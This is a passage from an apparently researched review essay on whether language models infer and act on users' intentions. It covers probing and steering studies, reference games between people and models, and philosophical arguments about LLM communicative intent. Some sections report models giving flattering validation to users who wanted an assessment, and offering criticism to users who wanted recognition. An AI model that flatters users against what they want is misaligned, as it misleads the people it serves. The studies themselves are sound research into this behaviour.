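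These models evidently respond to particular people, not only to groups. But Zhong and colleagues measured only behaviour, and a famous name could affect the reply by association alone, just as the word "researchers" could in the debates about AI consciousness. Articles that mention an AI safety researcher probably include more doubts about AI than most text does. The lower confidence also doesn't obviously serve anything Askell would want from the reply.

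### A test that would separate them

A belief about the user should affect the text differently from a switch between styles when someone other than the user will read it. Suppose the woman who missed her hearing asks a chatbot for a bedtime story for her four-year-old, with a note explaining to her why the story should help the child sleep. As the chatbot writes, researchers steer the model towards a university-educated user.

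| Part of the reply | If the direction represents the user | If it switches between styles |
|---|---|---|
| Note to the mother | More technical | More technical |
| Bedtime story | Unchanged | More technical |

The story matters because a model that represented the mother as a graduate would have no reason to use longer words in a story for her child. Researchers could also probe the model on the same request without steering it. A probe for the user's age should give "adult" even though the story calls for a childish style.

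Another approach is to change the user partway through a conversation. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines whether a model detects such a change and how quickly its replies adapt, using the user's age as its example. Suppose a girl has been chatting about her homework when a new message reads "This is her dad now." If the model represents its current user, its state should change at once. A tendency that depends on accumulated wording should change slowly, because nearly all the words in the conversation are still the girl's. The test would be stricter if the father kept writing in his daughter's style.

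Researchers could also choose a fact that has no style associated with it. Left-handed people, for example, don't write in a distinct style, and others don't use one when writing to them. If a user has mentioned being left-handed, instructions for cutting paper should change only where it matters which hand holds the scissors. Steering the model's representation of that fact should produce the same change.

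A model that passed all of these tests would have more than a switch between styles, though philosophers would still dispute whether it intended anything. Most existing probes look for demographic facts, which are of little use to the court's help service. The service needs to know what the woman wants from the reply. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) set out to read this kind of information from models' internal states in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*.

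## Whether models read a user's intent and act on it

A chatbot's reply may not fit what the user wanted because the model represented the user's intent incorrectly, or because it represented the intent correctly but that information didn't determine the reply. The reply can look the same in both cases. Researchers can distinguish them by probing the model's internal state for the user's intent and comparing the result with what the model writes.

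In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) used invented messages in which users show the model something they have made. Some want recognition and others want criticism.

### Two messages about a birdhouse

The two messages in each pair end with the same words, and only the opening shows what the user wants. In one pair, both users end by presenting a birdhouse and saying that it works now. The user who wants recognition begins by saying that they rarely show people what they make but are "proud of this one". The user who wants criticism begins with "Be blunt" and asks to hear about any flaws before publishing rather than after.

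Kwon wrote such pairs for 60 objects, with eight phrasings of each wish. Kwon then applied a linear probe to the state of Qwen2.5-3B, an open chat model with 3 billion parameters, just before the model began its reply.

Garg objected that a program that only counted words could match the scores of earlier probes. Kwon guarded against this by training the probe on seven phrasings of each wish and testing it on the eighth. A word-counting program scored 48 per cent on the eighth phrasing, which is no better than guessing. The probe scored 74 per cent at the model's sixth layer, 94 per cent at the eighteenth and 100 per cent at the twenty-fourth.

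The probe might still have detected the presence of an instruction rather than what the user wanted, because "be blunt" is an instruction and the openings that ask for recognition contain none. Kwon therefore rewrote those openings as requests, such as "please just celebrate this with me". On four models, the probe still scored between 95 and 100 per cent at the best layer, compared with 69 per cent for counting words.

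In all these messages the user says fairly plainly what they want, but in a harder version the model has to infer it. For example, someone who says the birdhouse is a birthday present for their mother probably wants praise, while someone putting it in a portfolio probably wants criticism. Probes on six models scored 87 to 95 per cent on such messages, compared with 65 per cent for counting words.

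Birthday presents are also a warmer subject than portfolios, so Kwon trained a probe only on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones. The probe was right 83 per cent of the time on Qwen2.5-3B but only 63 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. At least for Llama, warmth may account for much of the score on inferred wishes.

The base versions of these two models scored 99 per cent on the stated wishes. Learning to continue human text is evidently enough for a model to distinguish a person who wants praise from one who wants criticism.

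### How often the reply respected the wish

The probe identified the user's wish for recognition every time, but only 65 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B's replies respected it. The rest offered unrequested feedback, as in "I'm here to help you with any feedback or guidance you need". Kwon scored the replies with a list of telltale phrases. Kwon and two other people then checked a sample of 60 without knowing which replies came from the steered model. By majority vote, they judged that 71 per cent of the unsteered model's replies respected the wish.

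These failures are mild, and some may not be failures. In one reply, the model offered to read the user's short story and give feedback "if you're willing to share". The user had announced a story without including it, so asking for it was reasonable.

Kwon describes the user's intent as "discarded", meaning that the ordinary reply does not act on it. That is too strong, because what users wanted did affect the replies, though not reliably. Qwen2.5-3B offered feedback to 35 per cent of users who wanted recognition, whereas users who wanted criticism received feedback 63 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

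An explicit instruction about what the user wanted raised the figure from 65 to 93 per cent. A vague instruction to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered it from 65 to 45 per cent, although the margins of error overlap slightly. Kwon suggests that the model interpreted the vague instruction as permission to help.

### Steering towards recognition

Kwon then steered the models towards the state associated with a wish for recognition. The table shows how often each model respected that wish.

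| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The probe scored 100 per cent on all six models, but only the first three often failed to follow the wish. For the other three, the improvement is within the margin of error. Size does not explain the difference, since Phi-3.5-mini is one of the smallest models and followed the wish most often. Kwon also probed a 32-billion-parameter model without steering it. The probe scored 99 per cent, and the model followed the wish 78 per cent of the time.

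On Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was already perfect at layer 24, but steering worked only from about layer 28. Kwon takes this as a sign that the model represents the wish before using it, but concedes that the same delay is common for information that models do act on. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also distinguishes the direction best for reading a concept from the one best for changing a model's output.

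Kwon tested whether any disturbance as large as steering would reduce offers of feedback as much. On each of two models, none of 48 random changes of the same size had as large an effect.

This direction might simply suppress feedback, whatever the user wants, which is harder to rule out. When Kwon applied the same steering to users who had asked for criticism, the share who received any fell from 77 to 7 per cent on one Qwen model, from 80 to 12 per cent on another, and from 68 to 42 per cent on Llama. The steering could have this effect by changing the model's representation of what the user wants or by suppressing feedback directly. Kwon replies that the steering direction is almost at right angles to the feedback direction, which separates replies with feedback from replies without it. This is only weak evidence against direct suppression, because a model could have several unrelated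 directions that all reduce feedback, and Kwon calls the estimate of the feedback direction noisy.

Another test compared users who wanted a difficulty heard with users who wanted it solved, and again the messages didn't state which they wanted. Probes scored 71 to 86 per cent, against 57 for counting words, but steering did no better than random changes. The causal evidence therefore comes mainly from the contrast between recognition and criticism. It also comes from one independent researcher, who wrote the messages and tested only open models of modest size.

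### Knowing and applying in other tasks

Similar gaps appear in tasks that involve no user. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories in which a character lacks some important information. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to judge whether Mary knows about the mould, predict whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and judge whether paying was reasonable.

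GPT-5 correctly answered 98.5 per cent of the questions about knowledge, but only 64.4 per cent of those about behaviour and 40.0 per cent of those about reasonableness. Each question had two possible answers, so 40.0 per cent is worse than guessing. The model often judged characters as if they had known what only the reader knew.

Reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what the character knew raised its score from 67 to 97 per cent on behaviour and from 25 to 84 per cent on reasonableness. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found a larger gap in Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 99.4 per cent on knowledge and 28.9 per cent on behaviour. A reminder raised its behaviour score to 63.2 per cent. They caution that such a recovery does not prove the model already had all the knowledge it needed. The size of the gap varied with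 the model and the test, and in one case the gap was reversed.

A model can act against what it has just reported. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze drawn in text. They describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and then moved that way. They tested only one model in one maze.

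### Replies that follow from a misreading

In other cases the model seems to act on a wrong reading of what the user wants. Cheng and colleagues studied replies that flatter people who ask whether they have behaved badly. When they asked models to describe what each user in these conversations wanted, the most common two-word phrase in the answers was "seeking validation". They then trained probes on such assumptions and used the probes to steer replies. Llama's replies became more validating when they strengthened the assumption that users wanted emotional support or validation, and less validating when they strengthened the assumption that users wanted information.

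The models' assumption that users want validation may be reasonable for conversations between people. Cheng and colleagues wrote 48 messages that hinted at a wish for reassurance, and asked people what response they would expect. People expected reassurance or sympathy in 94 per cent of answers when the message was addressed to another person, but in only 58 per cent when it was addressed to an AI system. In the rest, they expected information. The models gave high scores for validation-seeking, as if the user were talking to a friend. Cheng and colleagues think models learned this from human conversations, but did not test it. They decline to call the assumptions beliefs, and note that their probes may have picked up associated wording.

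Kwon's models gave criticism to people who wanted praise, while these models gave comfort to people who often wanted an assessment. Both kinds of reply fail, but only the second looks like a mistake about what the user wants.

A model can also misjudge a person from their writing style. In Lee's test, the 17-year-old's exam answer begins "Happiness is a concept that has numerous interpretations depending on the person", while the 45-year-old's mentions season tickets for ice hockey. The table shows the share of answers that each model matched to the right writer. Guessing would give 33 per cent. For the last column, the models estimated the youngest writer's age without being given options.

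| Model | No context | Told that it was a college exam | Youngest writer's age, no options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 69% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 61% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 54% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 29% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 21% | 0% |

A teenager was writing formally for a teacher, as register theory would predict. The weaker models took the formality as a sign of who the writer was rather than of the occasion. DeepSeek V4 attributed his answer to an adult in 38 of 42 attempts. Being told about the occasion did not necessarily help. Claude Fable 5 did significantly worse when told the answers came from a community-college exam.

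DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate model, but once it had the right answers, it mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, more than any other model. This resembles the gap between having knowledge and applying it, but the model wrote those explanations after seeing the answers, so they don't show what it could have used beforehand.

The test is also harder than it looks, because Lee chose answers that run against the usual pattern. Lee acknowledges that formal writing and greater age often go together in ordinary text. An adult was therefore a sensible guess from the wording alone. No people took the test, so it is unknown whether they would have done better with these three short texts.

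### Newer chatbots

Outsiders cannot probe the leading commercial models, but the models' replies suggest that they sometimes take account of unstated wishes. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 about 3,000 Reddit posts, half from venting forums and half from advice forums. They removed every post that contained the words "vent" or "advice". Replies to the venting posts were 0.58 standard deviations more soothing, a moderate difference. However, venting posts also express more distress, and a model could respond to the distress without detecting that the writer wanted to be heard. Chi and colleagues therefore call the difference an association.

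In other tests, models still miss what users leave unsaid. In *EverydayBench* (2026), which grades AI agents on digital work for users, the best agents met the explicit request but missed an unstated need 16.5 times per 100 graded components. Cheaper agents did so 22.3 times. Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, had four models advise simulated people who had just learned of a relative's dementia. All four started solving problems before exploring the situation, although guidance on crisis support puts listening first. Neither study examined the models' internals, so the models may have failed to detect the needs, or detected them and not acted on them.

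### What a poor fit can show

Dentella and colleagues inferred from ChatGPT's uniform style that it could not recognise its readers' needs. Kwon's results undermine this inference, because they show that a model's reply can go against a user's wish even when a probe decodes that wish from the model's internal state without error. A style that does not suit its readers therefore does not prove that the model failed to represent what they wanted.

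This does not mean that ChatGPT represented its readers' needs in 2023. Nobody has published a probe of that model on the essay prompts, and those prompts described no reader whose wishes it could have detected. The misreadings that Lee and Cheng et al. found also show that some replies fit poorly because the model has a wrong idea of the person.

### Detecting an intent and having one

Even a perfect probe score concerns the user's intent, not the model's. A spam filter can detect that a sender is trying to sell something, but this doesn't show that the filter is trying to do anything. People can also recognize an intent without sharing it. A salesman may see that a customer wants to leave and still intend to keep him talking.

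*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) suggests how a program could represent intentions without starting with any of its own. People write with goals, so inferring the goals of whoever probably wrote a text can help a program predict it. Those inferred goals can then shape the continuation much as a writer's own intentions would. Andreas calls such programs models of intentional communication only "in a specific, narrow sense". The base models in Kwon's study fit this account, because knowing whether the birdhouse's maker hopes for praise helps to predict what the maker will write next.

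A chat model may still have aims as well, since anyone who tries to help must first find out what the other person wants. But the evidence for an aim has to come from what the model does once it has found out what the user wants. If the woman who missed her hearing tells the court's help service that its answer didn't help, a service that aims to help should work out what she didn't understand and try another explanation.

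## Reference games, where wording must fit what the partner knows

If the woman who missed her hearing calls the clerk she spoke to yesterday, "I'm calling about the train" may be enough. A clerk who has never heard of her needs the whole story. Both calls belong to the same register, so to choose the right opening she has to know what the clerk already knows, not just how people usually talk to court staff.

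Psychologists study this kind of adjustment with reference games. One player, the director, describes pictures so that another player, the matcher, can pick them out. They play several rounds with the same pictures, which are usually hard to name, so they have to invent names as they go.

### How people shorten and lengthen their descriptions

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated two students with a screen between them. Each had the same 12 cards showing tangrams, figures made from simple geometric shapes. One student, the matcher, had to put the cards in the same order as the other student, the director, and the two could talk freely. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs describe referring as joint work. The director offers a description, and the matcher either accepts it, perhaps just by letting the game go on, or asks for more. Together they try to keep their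 total effort low.

*Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) quotes one pair from that experiment. In the first round, the director said that a figure resembled someone trying to climb stairs, and the exchange took 54 words. In the third round, the figure was "the person climbing the stairs", and the exchange took 11 words. By the sixth, it was "stair climber", and the exchange took four.

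Practice alone does not explain such gains. *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), a study of 163 pairs, compared tangrams that partners had discussed repeatedly with others that merely appeared late in the session. The improvement was specific to the tangrams they had discussed.

Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark (1996) called these temporary agreements about how to see an object "conceptual pacts". They found that people in different conversations chose the same term for the same common object only about 10 per cent of the time. A program therefore cannot reliably predict from other people's texts which name a particular pair will settle on.

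The clearest evidence that the short names depend on the partner comes from the 1992 experiment, in which directors played six rounds with one matcher and then started again with a new matcher and the same figures. The experiment varied where the new matcher had been during the earlier rounds.

| New matcher during the earlier rounds | Director's words per figure, last round with old matcher | Director's words per figure, first round with new matcher |
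|---|---|---|
| Sat beside the director in silence | 8.81 | 15.42 |
| Watched and listened by video from another room | 11.25 | 22.59 |
| Did an unrelated task elsewhere | 8.24 | 30.43 |
| Sat in the room but could not see the figures | 9.76 | 45.51 |

The same director described the same figures in the same register, but the descriptions became nearly four times as long for a matcher who was new to the game. They less than doubled in length for one who had sat beside the director. Some of the extra words answered the new matcher's questions, so the increases reflect both players' behaviour.

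The video watchers had the same information as the silent neighbours, and the directors knew it, but pairs took 128 seconds to finish the first round with a video watcher and 70 seconds with a neighbour. Directors evidently relied on more than working out what each person had seen and heard. Horton and Gerrig's memory account could explain part of the difference, since a person who sat beside the director is a better reminder of the earlier conversation than one who was out of sight.

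### GPT-5.2 as director and matcher

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had people and GPT-5.2 play a similar game. (An LVLM, or large vision-language model, accepts images as well as text.) The director described 12 baskets in each of four rounds, and the players typed as many messages as they liked. GPT-5.2's instructions included advice to be concise, and it received the full message history.

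The table shows the average change from one round to the next. "Description words" are the content words that described the baskets, excluding questions and confirmations.

| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy, percentage points | All words | Description words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 32 | +4.0 | −74.9 | −36.6 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 18 | −5.3 | No clear change | No clear change |
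| GPT-5.2 and human | 17 | −15.3 | No clear change | −37.3 |
| Human and GPT-5.2 | 22 | No clear change | No clear change | −32.0 |

Human pairs started at 80 per cent accuracy and finished above 90. One pair ended up calling a basket the "scary rodent", and another referred to "the one we worked hard on last time", which only that partner could have understood. Pairs of GPT-5.2 began at 92 per cent and fell to 77. In the first round they used about three times as many words as people did, and they used no fewer in the last round. The matcher often repeated the whole description back to the director.

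GPT-5.2 shortened its descriptions for human matchers about as fast as human directors did, but the shorter descriptions did not help. Human directors kept more than half of their words from the previous round, while GPT-5.2 increasingly used new ones, so its partners had to work out again which basket it meant. Measuring only length would have made GPT-5.2 appear to be adapting to its partner.

Accuracy may also have fallen because GPT-5.2 lost track of the task rather than of its partner, since it sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. Zeng and colleagues had switched off its reasoning so that it would reply quickly. When they switched reasoning on, at any of three levels, pairs of GPT-5.2 scored between 92 and 100 per cent in the last round, though their descriptions remained long. These figures are rough, because they ran at most two games at each level, but they suggest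 that the lack of reasoning caused much of the decline.

### Agreement between models

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, got a better result from pairs of GPT-5. Their players swapped roles after each turn, and both learned each time whether the matcher had picked the right tangram. Over five blocks, accuracy rose from 56 to 99 per cent for GPT-5 pairs and from 81 to 93 per cent for human pairs. The human pairs' messages shrank from 20 words to 6, but GPT-5's only went from 58 to 56.

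The GPT-5 pairs must have used the history of the game, because their first descriptions often failed. But their improvement could have come from repeating whatever had worked, without tracking what the partner knew. Pairs of one person and one GPT-5 reached only about 70 per cent.

In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its messages very short and shorten them as the game went on. When it then played with people, messages were as short as those in human pairs, but accuracy and the reuse of words were still lower. Pairs of GPT-5 models with the same instructions did very well. Jones and colleagues suggest that this is because both copies interpret the figures in the same way. If so, the model's descriptions may suit its partner only because they suit the model itself.

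Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested whether GPT-5's wording depended on its partner. They combined the messages of two players who had discussed the same tangram at about the same stage of their games, but with different partners. If shared history shapes the wording, real partners should have more expressions in common than these artificial pairs.

Among people, about one turn in five contained an expression that both real partners used, and spliced partners rarely had any in common. For GPT-5, 98 per cent of turns contained a shared expression, whether the partners were real or spliced. The difference in turn length weakens this comparison, because GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 words and people's about 7. Two long descriptions of the same figure will nearly always share a phrase, which leaves real partners almost no room to score higher. A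 finer measure, of how much shared wording recurred in each round, put GPT-5's real pairs slightly ahead of spliced ones in the middle of the game.

More generally, a model has less reason than people to be brief, because it doesn't tire of describing the same baskets again and again. A full description works for an old partner and a stranger alike, so a speaker that finds long descriptions effortless could know exactly what its partner knows and never need to use that knowledge. A considerate speaker would still want to save the partner some reading, and GPT-5.2 had been advised to be concise, so its long descriptions are moderate evidence that it had no record of what its partner knew, but not strong evidence.

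These games used models from 2025, before the GPT-6 series. In September 2026, *TRACE* still cited models' failure to shorten references as part of its motivation.

### Models that overhear human pairs

Speakers can hardly build on shared knowledge they can't follow. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the ability to follow it separately in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, by giving seven models the transcripts of ten human pairs. The pairs had matched pictures of baskets and dogs in 2001, and nobody had published the transcripts, so the models could not have seen them in training. After reading each round, a model had to put the pictures in the director's order.

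The human matchers made no mistakes. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest average score of any model in any round, at 76.5 per cent, and no open model exceeded 43 per cent.

People who overhear a game also do worse than people who play it, because they can't ask questions. In a 1989 experiment by Michael Schober and Herbert Clark, people who listened from the start got about 80 per cent right in the first round and 90 per cent by the fourth. Those who began listening in the third round got only 68 to 73 per cent, because they had missed the conversations in which the players developed the short names.

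The 2025 study concludes that models do not consistently improve as they read more, which is true across all the starting points it tested. But when GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash read from the first round, both improved significantly on baskets and on dogs, by 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points a round. Schober and Clark's overhearers improved by about 3 points a round. The materials differed, so the comparison is loose, but these two models fell short of people more in accuracy than in rate of improvement.

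Some of the difficulty had nothing to do with shared knowledge. GPT-4o scored 16 points higher on the dogs in the first round when it received one description at a time instead of a whole transcript. Other results do count against the models. Telling GPT-4o the right answers after each round made no significant difference. Showing it all four transcripts at once lowered its score on the last round of baskets by 26 points, although the extra information about how the partners had come to use their names should have helped.

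### Training a model on success and length

If models are long-winded because words cost them nothing, adding a cost should change their behaviour. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, did this with games between two models, a speaker and a listener. They used the base version of Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters. Each game had four pictures and 20 turns, so that every picture came up five times:

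1. Show the speaker the four pictures, the game so far and the picture to describe. Have it write four alternative descriptions.
2. Give each description to the listener, which also sees the pictures and the game so far, and record its guess.
3. Find the shortest description that led to a correct guess. Pair it with each alternative that was longer or led to a wrong guess.
4. Add one of the four descriptions, chosen at random, to the history of the game with the listener's guess, and go on to the next picture.
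5. After many games, adjust the speaker so that it becomes more likely to write the better description in each pair.

In an invented example, the target is a photograph of a red kite shaped like a fish, and another photograph shows a blue kite. The speaker produces these four descriptions:

| Description | Words | Listener's guess |
|---|---|---|
| "a red kite shaped like a fish" | 7 | Right |
| "red fish kite" | 3 | Right |
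| "a kite" | 2 | Wrong |
| "kite" | 1 | Wrong |

"Red fish kite" is the shortest description that works, so the training favours it over the other three. The training compares only descriptions written for the same turn, so it doesn't reward the speaker for being briefer than in an earlier round. The speaker can still learn to shorten its descriptions, because "fish" may fail at the start of a game but succeed once the listener has seen which picture "red fish kite" meant.

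Vaduguru and colleagues then tested the speaker with human listeners and new pictures. With photographs, its messages became 41 per cent shorter over the game while success rose by about 15 per cent. With tangrams, they became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. By the fourth repetition, people responded 52 per cent faster to its descriptions of photographs and 35 per cent faster to those of tangrams. The speaker also kept reusing its earlier words, which GPT-5.2 had not done with human partners.

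Both parts of the reward were necessary. A speaker trained only on success was more accurate overall, but its messages grew 7 per cent longer. A speaker trained only on length became so terse that a simulated listener did little better than chance.

### Audience design or a habit of shortening

The trained speaker's messages suited its listeners, but it may have learned only that a picture it has described before needs fewer words. Vaduguru and colleagues did not build in an explicit model of the listener. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), which trained models on examples of people shortening their references, notes that people do this to save effort and be more useful, while its models are aware of neither and only learn the pattern in the data. Vaduguru's training does include both effort and usefulness, but the researchers measured them, and the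 training would reward a habit that scores well as much as consideration for the listener.

Their games cannot distinguish these possibilities because the listener always saw everything the speaker had seen, so what had been said in the game always matched what the listener knew. To separate the two, researchers would have to change the listener halfway through, as Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark did, and tell the speaker who the new listener is.

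The researchers would have to keep the earlier conversation in the model's input. Without it, the model would give a long description simply because it had no short name to repeat. They should also measure the model's first message to the new listener, before any question or mistake prompts it to say more. The table shows what three kinds of speaker would do.

| Next listener | Shortens whatever it has described before | Starts again with anyone new | Fits the listener's knowledge |
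|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger to the game | Short | Long | Long |
| A newcomer who watched the whole game | Short | Long | Short |
| The first listener, returning | Short | Short | Short |

The newcomer who watched the game is the important case, because they are new to the speaker but already know what "stair climber" means. Testing with the stranger alone would not be enough, since a model could learn to give a long description whenever a new player is announced.

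Vaduguru's speaker would probably fail with the stranger, since its training never penalised a short name that the listener hadn't heard. Training with changing listeners would penalise such names, and the model might then learn to pass. The result would still have value, since people also learn from being misunderstood, but researchers would need to test the model on cases left out of training, such as a listener who joined in the third round or one who heard the names without seeing the pictures. A model that got these right would be relying on some representation of what each listener knows. That would come closer to audience design than any change of register does, although Grice's definition also requires an intention that the listener is meant to recognise.

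### Conveying a tone or identity without stating it

Reference games test whether a listener can identify an object, and *ExpressivityBench* (Tint, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to style. For example, one model has to write a poem that conveys sadness without mentioning it, and another, GPT-4o, has to choose the intended emotion from a list. The nine tasks cover qualities that include emotion, tone, genre, formality and the writer's apparent age, gender, politics and skill.

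The measure is mutual information, which is how much the receiver's guess reduces uncertainty about what the writer was told to convey. If a message is equally likely to be formal or casual, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A receiver who is always right removes all of it, while one who is right three times out of four for each kind removes only 0.19 bits. Tint and colleagues divide this figure by the total uncertainty, then divide the result by the score for human texts on the same task. A final score of 1 means that the receiver learns as much about what the writer was told to convey from a model's texts as from people's.

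| What the text should convey | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 3.32 | 2.55 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| Genre | 3.22 | 2.27 | 2.43 | 2.87 |
| Formal or casual register | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.47 |
| Writer's age | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.06 |
| Writer's politics | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| High or low writing skill | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

Tint and colleagues conclude that models convey emotion well but are worse than people at signalling identity. However, the models were told to convey a particular signal, whereas the human texts came from existing collections of poems, blogs, essays and messages. A blogger whose slang reveals her age may not have meant to reveal it, and students whose essays got low marks were surely not trying to seem unskilled. A high score shows that a model can produce recognisable signs on request, but the human baseline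 does not measure how well people do so on purpose.

The choice of receiver may also have helped one of the models. GPT-4o did the guessing, and it also got the highest score of all seven models on five of the nine tasks. Tint and colleagues chose it because it agreed with human readers 92 per cent of the time, but they checked this on texts written by people, not models. Like the pairs of GPT-5 in the tangram game, GPT-4o may be good at reading signs that it would have chosen itself. The prompts also did not specify a reader. A version closer to a reference game would tell the writer who the receiver is, since slang that marks someone as a teenager to one reader may mean nothing to another.

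## Philosophers on whether a language model can have communicative intentions

If a model gave a full description to a stranger and a short one to a returning listener, it would be using information about what each of them knew. Philosophers disagree about what else it would need to mean something by its words, and whether any LLM could meet that requirement.

We can compare their views using one chatbot reply. Suppose the court's online help service runs on an LLM, and the woman who missed her hearing has typed in her message. The service replies, "Don't worry, you can still get a new date. Send us form 12 by Friday." The short, plain and kind style suits her. A human clerk who wrote this would want her to believe that Friday was the deadline, and to believe it because she saw that he was telling her so, as Grice's definition requires. The LLM produced the same words by predicting one piece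 of text after another.

### Bender and Koller's octopus

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller asked how much anyone could learn about meaning from text alone. *The Octopus Test for Large Language Model AIs* recounts their story of two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and talk by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable between them and tries to pass itself off as B. It is good at detecting statistical patterns but can't see either island. In the hard case, described in lecture slides from the University of Washington, a bear attacks A, who asks for help building a coconut catapult. The octopus has never come across a coconut and has no idea what A needs.

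The argument's premises are that an LLM trained on text encounters only the forms of words, and that forms alone don't reveal what words are about. If both are true, an LLM can't learn what "coconut" refers to, so it can't intend to refer to coconuts or work out what somebody else intends by the word.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that referring to something takes much less contact with it than this. Suppose that ants crawling in the sand trace by chance the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that a student called Luke, who knows of Peano only from one inaccurate line he has read, texts the same sentence to a friend. The ants' pattern isn't about anybody, but Luke's text makes a false claim about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Luke can refer to Peano because the name reached him through a chain of speakers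 that goes back to Peano himself. The text that LLMs learn from has the same kind of history.

Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to prove that an LLM's words refer, because that depends on whether the LLM belongs to a community of speakers. They also set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. Their reply could connect the words "form 12" to a real form but would not show that anyone intended to tell the woman about it.

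The octopus may also differ from an LLM in both knowledge and aims. It knows nothing about coconuts, but it wants A to take it for B. An LLM has learned from a lot of text about coconuts and could probably describe a usable catapult, yet it may have no aims at all. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) denies that the octopus story disproves understanding, but accepts that it raises the question of agency. A language model doesn't start conversations, and the person who prompts it typically supplies the intent. Bender now also makes her point in terms of intent. Schlangen (2025) quotes a book by Bender and Alex Hanna that describes chatbot text as resembling communication "without any intent or thinking mind behind it".

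### Intentions and the meaning of a word

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that LLMs can't have those intentions. If they are right, the court's reply strictly means nothing.

They support the first premise by considering ambiguous words. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see it is a baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false, even though her listeners could easily have interpreted her words as true. They conclude that her intention helped to settle what "bat" meant.

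In the court's reply, "date" could mean a day or a fruit. If the program intended neither, then on this view the word meant neither. The woman reads it as a day because only that would help her. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call a meaning that readers supply this way "ersatz". They extend the point to every word, since a string of letters has meaning only under some convention, and other conventions are always possible. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English.

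The intentions they have in mind can be implicit. Sita doesn't have to think about zoology or conventions. It is enough that her concept of the animal, not of the sports equipment, leads her to say "bat".

They give several reasons why an LLM can't have even this much. Before an LLM processes any text, a program cuts the text into pieces based on how often strings of letters occur, and gives each piece a number that stays the same whatever the piece means. "Bat" therefore enters the model in the same form whether it means the animal or the equipment. Developers then train the model only to predict the next piece. The same kind of network can learn from brain scans or protein sequences, and it gets no indication that its numbers stand for language. Finally, the model picks each piece partly at random, whereas Sita chooses among different ways of expressing one thought.

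The first reason is weaker than it looks. Stone and Stojnić point out that a word starts with the same numbers in every sentence, but the model then adjusts them to fit the surrounding words. During training, the model learns to give "racket" different numbers near "tennis" and "serve" than near "din" and "banging", because this improves its predictions. Similarly, the internal state that leads to "date" in a message about a hearing should differ from the one that leads to it in a recipe. A state that varies with a word's sense and helps to produce the word is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye mean by an implicit intention.

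They could answer that the model only separates two patterns of neighbouring words, and that neither pattern is *about* days or fruit. But this is the octopus argument again, and Mandelkern and Linzen's reply applies to it. The point about chance adds little, since developers can set a model to always choose the most probable next piece of text, and nobody thinks that this would give it intentions.

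Mandelkern and Linzen also consider how much intention a speaker needs for her words to refer. On a demanding view, she must intend to refer to whoever fits her beliefs. Luke's case rules this out, because the person who fits his belief is Gödel. On a more modest view, she must intend the word to refer to whatever it refers to in her community. This can't require explicit thought, because young children refer to things without any idea of a speech community. The remaining option is an implicit intention to use words as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether an LLM could have one, but they warn against holding LLMs to a higher standard than children.

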